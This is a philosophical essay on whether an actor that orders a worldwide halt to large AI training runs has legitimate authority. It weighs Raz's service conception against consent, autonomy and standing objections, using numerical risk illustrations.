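The actor has no authority over anyone's choice of safety research, because nobody knows which approach will make AI safe and there is value in trying several. If four developers each try a different approach, and each approach has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 59%. Having all four follow the actor and work on its preferred approach would be better only if that gave the approach more than a 59% chance of working. The actor might still have authority over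 a narrower matter, such as experiments that deliberately make a model dangerous to study it.

In this example, the actor has authority in 12 of the 20 entries. It can still issue one general order to everyone, as governments do, but the order will bind each subject only on some matters. An actor that accepts Raz's conditions can't sincerely claim a right to obedience where it knows it doesn't meet them, so it should leave out the rule about safety research.

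A subject that the order doesn't bind may still have a duty not to interfere with the actor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this duty from a duty to obey. Foreign powers, for example, should not interfere in the activities of a legitimate state, although they don't have to obey its laws. Similarly, the limit on training size doesn't bind the university group, but the group shouldn't help a company evade it by hiding the company's chips in the group's machine room.

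### The laboratory that knows its own model best

The leading laboratory is the hardest case in the table. It knows its own models best, which seems to exempt it from the limit on training, as a pharmacologist's knowledge exempts her from rules about drugs. But if it starts a large training run, its rivals may abandon the halt and resume competing.

A laboratory may be the best judge of whether its next model would be dangerous, but it also has to decide whether to start training that model during a halt. That is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what its rivals would do.

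Suppose the laboratory correctly estimates that its run has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the actor estimates 5%. If the laboratory goes ahead, there is a 50% chance that its rivals will race, and a race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is then about 11%. If the laboratory complies, the chance of a race is only 10%, so the risk is 2%. Even if the run itself were perfectly safe, going ahead would raise the total risk from 2% to 10%. The run could still be justified if its benefits were great enough to outweigh the danger of a race.

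So the inspectors should probably defer to the laboratory about its model, but the laboratory should still obey the limit. Its position differs from that of the pharmacologist, who is free to take an unapproved medicine because other patients don't stop following their prescriptions when she does.

The laboratory could ask for an exemption that its rivals would accept. It might offer to pass an agreed safety test first, so that nobody had reason to fear the run itself. But the laboratory is already ahead, and a safe run would extend its lead, so rivals who fear losing might race to catch up. The laboratory could reduce this fear by sharing the new model with them or promising not to sell it. If such a scheme would work, the actor ought to adopt it, because the dependence thesis requires the actor to take the benefits of safe runs into account. Until the scheme exists, though, the limit binds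 the laboratory, because starting the run would still endanger the halt.

A halt might survive a few departures, which gives each developer an excuse to leave. Suppose ten developers could exceed the limit, and the halt collapses only when three have left. If nine of them each have an independent 10% chance of leaving, there is a 17% chance that exactly two will, and the tenth developer's departure would then end the halt. If a collapse raises the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, the tenth developer's departure adds about 3.4 points to that risk on average. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that its own departure would do no harm and still have a strong reason to stay.

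Coordination therefore restores nearly uniform authority over training size among the developers able to exceed the limit, and over internal use among those that could get far ahead by automating their research. It doesn't extend that authority to the university group on either matter, or to anyone's choice of safety research.

The actor might also argue that its authority covers the rule about safety research because any disobedience alarms other developers. If the laboratory ignored that rule, its rivals might suspect that it was about to break the limit too. But they would suspect this only because the actor had put both rules in one order. The actor could remove the alarm by announcing that the halt doesn't depend on the research rule, so it can't use that alarm to justify the rule.

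The reason for a duty also affects how long it lasts. If half of the world's developers abandoned the halt in its third year, the limit might no longer bind the leading laboratory, but it would still bind the small developer as long as the inspectors remained better judges of the danger than its own staff.

### When a developer's government orders it to continue

Suppose the leading laboratory's government fears that a rival state is ahead and orders the laboratory to start a run above the limit. The laboratory can't obey both the government and the halting actor.

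This conflict would not arise if the government merely allowed the run. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* explains that, on Raz's account, an authority that permits an action either cancels duties not to do it or excludes some of the reasons against it. A laboratory with permission to train a larger system can still choose not to. Many governments that oppose a halt would permit or subsidise large runs without requiring them, and the laboratory could then obey the halt order without disobeying its government.

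If the government orders the run, it has to pass the same test as the halting actor. It may have authority over the laboratory's taxes and office safety, but under the smallest-domain rule, that authority does not extend to a matter on which the government is known to judge badly. A government racing another state faces much the same pressures as a company racing its competitors. But it might have secret evidence that the rival state is already breaking the halt. Its order could then be better informed than the actor's, and the breach would already have weakened the actor's claim to be coordinating developers.

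The laboratory's government and the actor could also both be better judges than the laboratory. Suppose that on whether a given run should go ahead, the laboratory would be right 60% of the time, its government 75% and the actor 90%, with independent errors. If only one of the two were giving orders, the laboratory would do better by following it than by deciding for itself. But when the two disagree, the actor is right three times out of four. A laboratory that can follow the actor therefore does worse by following its government instead, so the government's claim to authority fails on this matter, although it would have succeeded if the actor did not exist.

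Numbers like these are rarely available, and the service conception has no general rule for ranking national governments against international bodies. Raz does allow one authority's directives to count among the reasons that another should weigh, so the halting actor should take account of the laws that developers already live under when it writes its order. An order excludes only the reasons that the authority was entitled to weigh. A legitimate halt order would therefore displace the government's order if the government had signed a treaty giving the actor power to override national law on training runs. A private company would have no such power, so even if its halt order had some authority over the laboratory, the government's order would remain a reason for the laboratory to weigh.

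The scope of the government's own authority matters in the same way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instruction may pre-empt an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral. Likewise, a government's order might pre-empt the laboratory's commercial reasons for refusing the run, but the laboratory could still refuse because the run would endanger people in other countries. The threat of prison might excuse the laboratory's engineers for continuing, but it would not add to the government's authority.

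These conflicts also limit what the actor may do. According to the encyclopedia, a state's authority usually implies that outsiders have a duty not to interfere with it, or with its subjects' ability to obey. If the government had authority to order the run, the actor would have a strong reason not to disable the laboratory's chips. If the government's authority didn't extend to dangerous training runs, the actor would have no such reason, although attacking a data centre in the government's territory might still start a war.

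A government can weaken the actor's authority even if it has no authority of its own over the matter. If the laboratory obeys its government and begins the run, developers in other countries may reasonably conclude that the halt is no longer working. The actor would then lose its authority over developers that were bound only because it coordinated them, including some whose own governments had supported the halt.

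## Weighing the order against the value of deciding for oneself

A developer might accept that it would act better by following the halt order but still object that the decision was its own to make. Robert Paul Wolff's version of this objection, in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (1970), would defeat every claim to authority. Raz rejects that version but builds a more limited one into the independence condition.

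### Wolff's argument and Raz's reply

Wolff starts from the idea that people who can choose and reason are responsible for what they do. They therefore have an obligation to take responsibility, which means trying to find out what they ought to do by gaining knowledge, predicting outcomes and reflecting on their own motives. They may listen to advice, but they have to judge for themselves whether it is good. Wolff compares them to a mathematician who learns from a colleague by following the argument, unlike someone who hears an explorer describe a distant country and can only take the explorer's word for it.

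An authority claims that people should do as it says because it says so. Wolff argues that people who obey for this reason, without trying to work out whether the command is good, forfeit their autonomy. They stop taking responsibility for their acts, although they are still responsible for them. He regards autonomy as our primary obligation, so he concludes that no state has a right to its citizens' obedience.

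On Wolff's view, developers could still comply with the halt order in many cases. He imagines himself on a sinking ship where everyone is following the captain's orders about the lifeboats. He might do what the captain says to avoid causing confusion, but he doesn't think he would be obeying the captain, because he would do the same if people had started following a passenger. Similarly, a developer could stop because its rivals were stopping, without accepting that the actor had a right to command it. Wolff's view matters most for engineers who believe their next run is safe and know they could hide it. They would have to decide for themselves whether to start the run, and would treat the order only as evidence of what other people were likely to do.

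This argument can't show that the halting actor has less right to command than an ordinary safety regulator, because it applies equally to both. Critics have objected that it would also rule out promises. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house should usually turn up, even if something else seems slightly more worthwhile that morning. Wolff also grants that it can be reasonable to give up one's autonomy to a doctor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy is our primary obligation.

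Raz's reply allows that autonomy is important. Kirby reports that in 1979 Raz accepted that reason never justifies giving up one's right and duty to act on one's own judgement of what ought to be done, all things considered. But the things to consider include reasons for letting someone else decide. If a developer's engineers find that the actor's past safety assessments were much more accurate than their own, and so decide to follow it on large training runs, they have used their own judgement about whom to follow. They also have to keep using it, since the actor's assessments might get worse or the actor might start giving orders on matters it knows nothing about.

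Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argues that even if this reply succeeds, some tension between authority and autonomy remains, because one aspect of our autonomy gives way to another. The engineers keep control over whom they follow but give up control over whether to start the run. Gur seems to be right about this. An employee who freely chose her job still has less control over her working day than if she worked for herself. This isn't enough for Wolff's argument, since he has to show that nobody may ever accept such a loss. But people do lose some control by accepting authority, even when they have good reason to accept it.

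Gur also quotes a warning from Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his obedience experiments, that people who submit to authority can lose their sense of responsibility. If engineers get used to letting the actor decide what is dangerous, they might stop looking for dangers in runs below the limit. The actor could reduce this risk by asking them to keep testing their systems and to publish their disagreements with it, both of which pre-emption allows.

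### What makes a matter one's own to decide

Kirby points out that Raz uses "autonomy" in two senses. Raz's reply to Wolff relies on autonomy as a principle of rationality, which nobody can have reason to abandon. The independence condition protects autonomy as the value of partly creating one's own life, which other reasons can outweigh.

Raz's cases show how much the value of deciding for oneself varies. Parents sometimes let a child make poor decisions, such as spending all his pocket money on a toy that breaks the same day, so that he learns to make better ones. Choosing one's spouse is part of what makes a marriage valuable, and a couple matched by their parents would lack this even if the match was excellent. At the scene of an accident, a bystander loses almost nothing by letting someone else decide who phones for an ambulance, and the injured man may die if everyone insists on deciding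 for themselves.

The accident also differs from marriage in who bears the consequences. People who marry badly mostly harm themselves, although their children may suffer too, whereas a bystander who insists on acting his own way endangers the injured man. People have a stronger claim to make a decision themselves if it shapes their lives and its consequences fall mainly on them. For example, a climber may choose a route that could kill her, but not one where she would knock rocks onto a village.

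The value of a choice may also depend on whether the options are good. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* explains that, for Raz, autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, and bad options don't add to its value. On this view, a developer loses no valuable autonomy when the actor stops it from endangering people. The chapter concludes that Raz's claims are too strong. But even if he is right, the halt order takes away some valuable autonomy, because it also stops safe runs that developers could have had good reasons to choose.

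### A company choosing its products

The case for letting a company decide for itself is strongest when its founders have made it their life's work. Suppose five friends have turned down better-paid jobs to spend ten years building a small AI company. If the actor chose their products, the company might do better, but it would no longer be their project in the same way.

A company has no life of its own to shape, though, so its choices matter to autonomy only through the people involved. When a company has thousands of shareholders, most have no say in what its next model will be. The halt order also leaves most product decisions to the company, which can still choose what to build with its existing systems and whom to sell to. A restaurant's menu may express its chef's personality, but that doesn't entitle the chef to set the food safety standards.

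The order is harder to justify to a company that exists only to train ever larger systems, because it stops the founders' whole project for five years. If those systems seriously endanger outsiders, the actor still meets the independence condition, since the founders have no special claim to decide what risks other people should face. If the actor's only advantage were that it could tell which products would lose money, it would probably fail the condition, even with excellent commercial judgement, because people are generally entitled to make their own business mistakes.

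### A scientist choosing research

Scientists often have a more personal stake in their work than companies do. A scientist may spend decades on one question, and the way she pursues it can be as much her own as a novelist's books. Deciding for herself also teaches her to judge which ideas are promising.

But scientists already accept limits on how they pursue their questions. A medical researcher can choose which disease to study, but needs an ethics committee's approval before giving patients an experimental drug. For most AI researchers, the halt order would be a similar limit, because they could still study existing systems and train smaller ones. Someone who wants to know what happens in systems larger than any yet built would lose much more, because she couldn't pursue her question at all.

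The moratorium on recombinant DNA research also stopped some scientists from pursuing their questions, but it ended within about a year, and scientists had agreed to it themselves. A five-year halt would take up an eighth of a 40-year career and could last for an entire doctorate. Even so, a scientist can't justify a dangerous experiment just by how much it means to her. The actor would meet the condition if the larger systems were a serious danger to other people, but the actor should help those who lose most, for example by giving them more access to the largest existing systems.

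### A patient waiting for a treatment

Suppose a woman has a disease that will kill her within three years, and AI might help researchers find a treatment in time. Few decisions matter more to a person than how to face a fatal illness. If the actor banned her from taking a drug because AI had helped discover it, the ban would probably fail the independence condition, even if the actor understood the drug's risks better than she did.

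The halt order doesn't tell her to do anything, though, so she isn't one of its subjects and the condition doesn't strictly apply to her. Her interest in living is still among the reasons developers have to continue, and the actor has to weigh it when deciding whether to order a halt. Losing an option can also affect her autonomy as much as a command would, since she can't go on shaping her life if she dies.

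The condition would apply directly to a billionaire with the same disease who wanted to pay for a large training run to find a cure. Suppose continuing AI development carries a 5% chance of killing everyone, but otherwise gives him a 30% chance of getting a treatment in time. His chance of surviving is then 28.5%, compared with zero if development stops. Continuing is better for him, but it exposes his healthy neighbour to a 5% chance of death for little or no benefit. A patient may reasonably insist on trying an unproven pill, but not an experimental virus that could spread to everyone in the town. The billionaire's training run is more like the virus, so the decision isn't his alone.

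### A people choosing its technological future

Some choices about technology also matter to a nation partly because its citizens make them together. In 1978, Austrians voted by a margin of about one percentage point not to start up a nuclear power station their country had already built. A foreign committee of experts might have judged the risks more accurately, but Austrians would have lost something by not deciding for themselves, even if the result had been the same.

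It is unclear whether the independence condition covers this loss, because Raz framed the condition for a person deciding for herself. In a country with 40 million voters, each voter has a tiny share in any decision, and so loses very little individual control when the actor takes that decision away. If only individual losses count, self-determination gives a nation almost no protection against the actor.

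Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that democracies' authority can't rest entirely on how sound their decisions are. He thinks Raz fails to explain why people might have moral reasons to comply with a democratic decision apart from its useful effects. If he is right, an actor that overrode a vote would have to show more than that its own decision was better. Raz's theory could allow for this by extending the independence condition to groups, so that it was met only when acting well mattered more than a people deciding for itself. Alternatively, self-determination could be one of the further moral considerations that Raz thinks may count against an authority even when it meets both conditions. Extending the independence condition seems simpler, because that condition already compares the value of a good decision with the value of making it oneself.

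An extended condition would still have to specify which people should decide. If a country of 50 million voted to allow training runs that endangered all eight billion people on Earth, fewer than 1% of those at risk would live in that country. Other nations might have chosen to avoid the danger, and their self-determination counts too. This supports some restraint on the country, but it doesn't show that the halting actor should impose it. A laboratory with a few thousand employees represents humanity even less than a country does.

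The actor has a better argument if its halt is temporary. Some of the halt's effects can't be reversed, since some people will die before it ends and countries that were about to catch up with their rivals may lose their chance. But after a five-year halt, nations can still decide to build larger AI systems, whereas they may never get another choice if one of those systems escapes human control.

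In many countries, the order would also take the decision away from companies rather than from the public, because neither voters nor parliaments have decided whether large training runs should go ahead. The actor has much more to justify where a nation has debated the question and chosen to continue. Even there, the danger to other nations could be great enough for the actor to meet the condition. Whether the actor also needs the nation's consent is a separate question.

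### When conforming and deciding can't be compared

The independence condition requires comparing the value of acting well with the value of deciding for oneself. Placani objects that these values may be incommensurable, in which case a subject can't say which matters more or know whether an authority meets the condition.

Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. If two jobs were exactly equally good, an extra £100 a year would make one better. But an extra £100 usually won't make a difference to someone who can't decide between becoming a musician and becoming a doctor. Grant (2014), a thesis on how judges reason, argues that even a large improvement may not be enough. It is then reasonable, though in a sense arbitrary, to decide either way in a range of cases.

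Raz anticipated the objection and replied that it wrongly assumes the two values are unrelated. The boy with the broken toy shows how they can be related, since deciding badly now may help him act on his reasons later. But as Placani says, a connection between two values doesn't make them comparable. Raz also concedes that the two are often very different and may be incommensurable, and he admits the "uncomfortable" result that "whether one is then subject to authority is undetermined".

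This is a serious problem for some subjects of the halt order but not all. Suppose a scientist's research carries a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would kill ten people. It may be impossible to say whether avoiding that risk matters more than letting her choose her life's work, and the answer may be no clearer at one in 100,000. At one in ten, she has no reasonable case for deciding alone. Incommensurability therefore leaves a range of unclear cases between clear ones, and if Grant is right, that range could be wide.

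In the unclear cases, the actor can't honestly claim a right to obedience. Developers would still have their ordinary reasons to avoid endangering people, but the order wouldn't clearly add a duty to stop. Grant argues that the authority of law can sometimes give people a conclusive reason to choose one of two incommensurable options. For example, a government with authority over roads can set a speed limit of 30 when 40 would be just as reasonable. Similarly, an actor with authority over large training runs could choose between several reasonable limits, but its order couldn't settle whether it had that authority.

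The possibility of human extinction seems to make the comparison much easier, because hardly any career or business would matter more than even a small reduction in the risk that everyone dies. This is the actor's best argument that it meets the independence condition. But a tiny chance of extinction is as weak a ground here as it was in the comparison of mistakes, so the actor needs good evidence that the danger is real and that this order would reduce it.

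### The length and breadth of the halt

A longer or broader halt leaves people with less to decide for themselves. The table below shows whether the actor would meet the independence condition under three possible orders, assuming it has shown that large training runs are seriously dangerous but has not shown this for small ones.

| | Large runs, five years | Large runs, no end date | All AI research, five years |
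|---|---|---|---|
| **Company choosing products** | Yes | Yes, while the danger lasts | No, for safe products |
| **Scientist choosing research** | Yes | Yes, while the danger lasts | No, for safe research |
| **People choosing its future** | Yes, with the choice left open afterwards | Undetermined | No, for safe uses of AI |

An order with no end date has different effects on companies and nations. A company has no right to endanger outsiders in year six if the danger is as great as in year one. But a nation that can never reconsider the halt has lost control over part of its future, and that loss may be impossible to compare with the remaining danger. After 20 years, many adults living under the order would have been children or unborn when it began.

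An order that banned all AI research, even for only five years, would be much harder to justify. It would stop a student from training a tiny system on her laptop to recognise birdsong, which endangers nobody. The actor might reply that small experiments could reveal methods that make larger systems more dangerous. That could justify restricting those experiments, but not every AI project.

A shorter halt isn't always easier to justify, because it may end too soon to do much good, as in Gan's model. Stopping a scientist's work for one year may be worse than stopping it for five if the one-year halt achieves nothing. But if researchers solve the safety problem in the third year of a five-year halt, the actor should end it early, because the last two years would keep the scientist from her work without making anyone safer.

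The actor could also keep renewing the order. A five-year halt with four renewals would last 25 years, and developers might have accepted the first five only because they expected to get the decision back. Each renewal therefore needs its own justification, based on the danger at the time. Developers would have more reason to believe that the halt would end on time if the actor needed an independent body's agreement to extend it.

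## Objections that the actor lacks consent or standing to command

Many philosophers would deny that an actor may command anyone, even if it judged AI danger well, ended the race between developers and left them free on every matter that is theirs to decide. Some think developers must first agree to its authority. Others think it needs standing, a relation to the people it commands that entitles it to command them, and that good judgement alone can't provide this.

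### Whether authority needs consent

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody has political authority over them unless they have agreed to it. A. John Simmons, a leading recent defender of this view, distinguishes whether a state does enough good to be worth having from whether it has a right to rule a particular person. If a gardener you never hired tidies your lawn while you are away, you don't owe him a fee, however well he does it. Simmons concludes that most citizens have no general duty to obey their states, since few ever agreed to.

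A Lockean would say that a developer has no duty to obey a halt order it never accepted, however much good the halt does. But Locke also thought that people have duties not to harm one another even where there is no government, and that anyone may enforce those duties. The actor might therefore be free to stop a dangerous run without having any authority.

Raz replies that consent theorists assume that consent creates obligations without explaining why. Sometimes it creates none, as when someone agrees to commit a violent crime. According to Himma, Raz thinks an agreement to accept an authority usually binds people only if something like the normal justification condition already holds. On this view, an actor that meets Raz's conditions has authority without anyone's consent.

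Consent has a small role in the service conception. According to *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Raz allows that it can strengthen a duty to obey and express trust in a government. It can also create authority in a few cases, when deciding a matter for oneself is good but optional. A developer's choice of safety research may be one of these cases. The actor otherwise has no authority over that choice, but an inexperienced developer could agree to let the actor choose its research projects for a year, and would then have a duty to work on them.

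Adams argues in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority* that Raz undervalues consent because he asks when it makes sense to defer to someone, instead of who has the right to decide. You might do very well to let an interior designer redecorate your home, but she may do it only with your permission. Raz has a fair answer in the case of the halt, since nobody has a right to decide alone whether to endanger outsiders. But this answer doesn't show who does have the right to decide, which could belong to a court or a parliament as easily as to the halting actor.

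Raz's doubts about consent to governments depend partly on how much power governments claim. The halt order covers one activity for five years, so a developer could know roughly what it was agreeing to. Its consent might therefore count for more than a citizen's supposed consent to everything a state does.

### What could count as consent to a worldwide halt

The clearest kind of consent would be every developer's signature. If ten developers could exceed the limit and each had an independent 90% chance of signing, the chance that all ten would sign is about 35%. Those that refuse are likely to include the careless developers, which are the most important ones to halt.

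Even if everyone signed, signatures alone might not be enough. Himma points out that if your duty to obey rests only on your own consent, you can end it by changing your mind. He thinks an agreement binds people when they rely on one another. In his example, Tom promises to meet Mary at the library, but Mary says she doesn't believe him and leaves. Tom breaks no obligation by staying at home, because Mary never accepted the promise. A laboratory is in much the same position if it announces that it will respect a halt and its rivals dismiss the announcement.

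Himma describes an agreement that would create a duty to obey. Competent parties accept both the authority and some way of enforcing its directives, nobody obtains their consent unfairly, and each gives up something of value because the others do. The authority must then decide in good faith, considering only what properly bears on what the parties should do. He doubts that any legal system meets all these requirements, but an agreement among ten companies might. That agreement would fail the fairness requirement if the actor had threatened the companies' chips to make them sign.

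Himma concludes that the normal justification condition isn't necessary for authority. Suppose ten developers agree to accept inspectors' rulings on which runs are safe. One developer is right 85% of the time and the inspectors 80%, so it would judge its own runs better alone. But if it ignores a ruling, it cheats the nine others, which stopped work because it promised to stop too. Raz could reply that the others' reliance is now one of the developer's reasons, so it conforms better to its reasons by obeying. This is plausible, but the agreement then provides much of the justification that superior judgement was supposed to provide.

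Locke also thought people could consent tacitly, for example by travelling on a country's roads. David Hume objected that a poor man who can't afford to leave his country hasn't agreed to its laws by staying. Hume compared such a man to someone carried aboard a ship asleep, who could escape the captain's rule only by jumping into the sea. Under a worldwide halt, developers couldn't escape the order by moving to another country. They could leave the AI business, which is a smaller sacrifice than leaving home, but a developer who stays in business after publicly rejecting the order has hardly agreed to it.

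Buying chips might be a better sign of consent. If chipmakers sold their most powerful chips only to customers who accepted the limit, a developer that bought those chips would have agreed to the limit. But its agreement wouldn't cover chips it already owned, and would be weaker evidence of consent if the actor had forced every chipmaker to impose the same terms.

A third possibility is hypothetical consent. John Rawls, a political philosopher, asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. A developer that didn't know whether it would be leading the race, losing it or living near someone else's laboratory might well choose a halt. But if you would have sold me your house yesterday for a fair price, I still have no right to move in today. The thought experiment may show that a developer has good reasons to accept the halt, but Raz's conditions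 already test for such reasons, and the actor still lacks the developer's actual agreement.

Consent through governments is more promising, because states can explicitly sign treaties and there are few enough of them to negotiate. But a company in a state that signs hasn't itself agreed to anything. The treaty binds the company only if its government has authority to commit it, and *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* notes that few citizens have done anything that amounts to consenting to their government's enormous claims of power. A company in a state that refuses to sign hasn't consented even indirectly. A treaty can therefore give a coalition the consent of states, which matters a great deal in relations between them, but not the consent of every developer.

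### An adviser who is never wrong

Himma also denies that meeting the normal justification condition is enough for authority. He imagines an adviser who is never wrong about morality and always directs people to do exactly what morality requires. People ought to do what the adviser directs, but only because morality already requires it, so the directive adds nothing to their obligation. If perfect judgement can't create a duty to obey, judgement that is merely better than the subject's can't either.

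Suppose the halting actor publishes a list of dangerous runs, and the list is never wrong. A developer that starts a listed run wrongs the people it endangers. On Himma's view, the developer would wrong them just as much if the actor had never given an order.

An obvious reply is that some directives, such as a rule about which side of the road to drive on, do change what people ought to do. Himma answers, much as Green does about conventions, that driving on the wrong side is seriously wrong because other drivers are following the rule, whoever made it, and could be killed. Likewise, breaking a working halt would do just as much harm if the limit had first appeared in a newspaper.

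The example of the infallible adviser makes this argument look stronger than it is, because the adviser's directives never differ from what people should do anyway. Suppose an actor that is right 90% of the time mistakenly forbids a safe run, and a developer that is right 70% of the time goes ahead with it. Raz would say that the developer has breached a duty, because the developer does best by deferring and can't tell which of the actor's decisions are mistakes. Himma would say that the developer has breached no duty created by the order, although it may have been reckless to trust its own tests. Recklessness explains much of what seems wrong here, but not why a developer should respect a limit chosen from several equally safe ones, which Raz's account explains better.

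Himma's second example compares two imaginary countries. The officials of Coercia always pass the right laws, but they despise their citizens as an inferior race and never listen to them. The elected officials of Consentia are no wiser than their citizens but consult them about everything important. The normal justification condition implies that Coercia's government is legitimate and leaves open whether Consentia's is, which Himma thinks is the wrong result. He adds that the condition sets no limits on enforcement, so a government that was right about where people should park could execute them for parking in front of a fire hydrant.

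Himma tests only the normal justification condition, and many of Coercia's laws would fail the independence condition. This reply gives the halting actor little help, because a halt to dangerous training runs can pass both. Raz also accepted that meeting both conditions is not always sufficient, and contempt for the people one commands is plausibly one reason why. An actor that set the limit perfectly but refused to hear developers' objections would have the same fault as Coercia's officials.

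### The alarm clock and the cooking teacher

Stephen Darwall, a moral philosopher, thinks that Raz bases authority on the wrong kind of fact. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) explains his view with the example of someone standing on your foot. You have the standing to demand that he move and to hold him accountable if he doesn't. Other people can demand it too, as members of the moral community. Darwall argues that authority, valid demands, the reasons they create and accountability all depend on one another, so nobody can derive any of them from facts that include none of them. The fact that someone would benefit from obeying you includes none of them, so it can't show that you have authority over that person.

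In one of Darwall's examples, an alarm clock plays a recording of an order to get out of bed. You might do well to treat the order as binding, but you don't have to answer to the clock if you go back to sleep. Darwall thinks the same would be true if you hired a person to stand by the bed and give the order. Similarly, a student in a cooking class may cook better by following the teacher's instructions exactly, but the teacher can't demand that the student follow them.

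Darwall denies that the normal justification condition is either necessary or sufficient for authority. He thinks it seems to establish authority only when the subject's reasons already involve being accountable to someone. On his view, the halting actor's warnings might be so reliable that every developer should follow them, without any developer having to answer to it.

A developer's reasons include its accountability to the people its training runs endanger. The halting actor can therefore demand that the developer stop endangering them, but so can any member of the public. An order to train nothing above a particular size for five years is different, because it imposes a new duty, and the actor needs the power to do that. Raz draws a similar distinction in his reply to Darwall. He takes Darwall to be explaining who may demand that people perform the duties they already have, while he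 himself is explaining how someone can impose new ones.

Star and Delmas agree with Raz about the examples. They think a life coach could have authority over a client who needs to get up at seven, even if nobody would morally blame the client for staying in bed. They suggest that we hesitate to accept such authority because we rarely know what is best for another adult. If a teacher knew exactly what was best for her student, and the student had good grounds for believing this, her directives would seem authoritative. They would even say that an alarm clock could have authority.

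A defender of Darwall could answer that the coach's authority comes from a contract. Star and Delmas consider a stranger who has secretly collected very accurate information about you and arrives with an instruction that would change your life. It seems clear that you don't have to obey him. They explain this by saying that you lack the well-founded trust in him that you would have in a coach you had chosen carefully.

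Their explanation covers only part of the case. If the stranger proved beyond doubt that he was right, you would be foolish to ignore him, but it would still be odd to say that you had to answer to him. Star and Delmas can accept this because their idea of authority is very broad. They think any directive from outside yourself can have authority, including the fact that someone in front of you is in pain. In that sense, good evidence of danger already has authority over developers. The halting actor makes the stronger claim that developers have a duty to stop because it told them to.

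### How the actor decides and what role it holds

*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that people reasonably care how governments reach decisions, even good ones. Patients, by contrast, don't usually care whether their doctor has read the research herself or asked a colleague, as long as the treatment is right. A government that shuts people out denies them a say in matters that shape their lives, treats them as less than equals, and distributes power unfairly. Hershovitz concludes that meeting the normal justification condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a political authority to be legitimate.

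This is a strong objection to a laboratory whose directors set a worldwide limit in a private meeting. The directors may be experts on the technical part of the decision. In the original comparison of mistakes, for example, their tests could show that following the actor means 12 needless stops for every disaster prevented. But no test can show whether a disaster is more than 12 times as bad as a needless stop, particularly if the stop delays a treatment that some people need. Hershovitz says that nobody generally has a better claim than anyone else to decide questions of value like this.

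Raz could include fair procedures among a developer's existing reasons. A developer that has reason to respect fairly made decisions would then conform better to its reasons by obeying them. Hershovitz replies that if Raz's condition for legitimacy can include procedures, it can accommodate any theory of legitimacy that turns out to be true, so it no longer competes with other theories. Raz accepts that participation is valuable enough to justify somewhat worse decisions. Hershovitz would tolerate more of these worse decisions than Raz would, but he admits that a fair procedure could produce such disastrous results that people would have to give it up.

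That admission matters when the possible disaster is human extinction. It gives people a reason to act without a democratic decision if they have no time for one. But it doesn't follow that whoever acts gains the authority a democratic decision would have had.

In a later paper, *The Role of Authority* (2011), Hershovitz argues that authority has no single function, and that being able to perform one would not be enough to give anyone authority. To justify the authority of a chef, a teacher or a parent, we have to justify the practice that the role belongs to. A diner who cooks better than the chef still has no authority over the kitchen staff. In Literary Hub's *Parenting 101*, washing the dishes becomes a child's job only when his parent tells him to do it. A neighbour who told him the same thing wouldn't make it his job, even if she knew more about bringing up children.

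Hershovitz's view that authority comes from roles within practices rejects Raz's approach of starting from what authority is for. It also poses a problem for a halting actor, because no existing practice includes the role of stopping AI development worldwide. A harbour master, by contrast, has a recognised office, with rules about who appoints her and what she may order. But every office was new once, so the actor could argue that people should create this one. A woman who takes charge at the scene of an accident has no office either. Hershovitz could say that she has a role in an informal practice of following whoever takes charge until the ambulance comes. If so, that practice is easy to justify partly because her authority ends so quickly.

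Lazar argues that power must be held by the right people, as well as used for good purposes and in acceptable ways. This requirement applies even to an actor that destroys chips without giving orders. He notes that AI companies describe the restrictions on their chatbots as efforts to align them with human values. He thinks this is partly true, but that the companies also use the restrictions to govern the people who talk to the chatbots. A laboratory that halted its competitors might likewise be sincere about safety and still govern people who had never given it that power.

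Lazar's demand that the right people act doesn't reject the normal justification condition, but it implies that meeting the condition isn't enough. The right people would most naturally be those the halt would affect, acting through institutions they control. But if those institutions can't act in time, insisting on the right people could mean that nobody prevents the catastrophe.

### Emergencies

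Defenders of a halting actor can reply that if it waits for authorisation, people may lose what the authorisation was supposed to protect. In an example from Adams, you are hiking with a friend who is a doctor, far from any phone signal, when you find several unconscious and badly injured hikers. Nobody has elected your friend or put her in charge, but Adams thinks she has authority over you while you help them.

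Adams sets four conditions for authority, and the doctor meets them all:

- **Duty:** you already have a duty, here to help the injured, that is important enough to override your right to decide for yourself.
- **Precedence:** you are more likely to fulfil that duty by following her commands, which is roughly Raz's normal justification condition.
- **Acceptance:** she understands that she is commanding you, and accepts responsibility for what follows.
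- **Trustworthiness:** she is competent, and committed enough to the right reasons for you to put yourself in her hands.

Under these conditions, an actor must still pass Raz's test, but passing it is not sufficient for authority. They also explain why a stranger who tells a smoker in the street to stop has no right to command it, even if the smoker would be better off obeying. Adams thinks that if the doctor mainly wanted to study hiking injuries, she would fail the trustworthiness condition, and you should check each instruction for yourself. A laboratory that mainly wanted to keep its lead over its rivals would fail it too. An institution can show commitment to the right reasons through its rules and ways of holding it accountable, so the actor's staff don't need to be exceptionally virtuous.

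A halting actor might meet all four conditions during an emergency. Developers have a serious duty not to endanger people, and the actor could help them fulfil it, accept responsibility for the halt and be trustworthy. But the halt order lasts five years, whereas the hikers' emergency ends when a rescue team arrives.

Suppose racing carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, and a treaty takes a year to negotiate. The risk over that year is about 11% if the race continues, but only about 1% if the actor first imposes a temporary halt that cuts the monthly risk to 0.1%. The emergency could justify the temporary halt, but once the halt is working, the actor has little excuse for not seeking authorisation for the remaining four years. An actor that issued a one-year order and asked governments to decide whether to extend it would have a much better case.

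### A duty to obey or a permission to act

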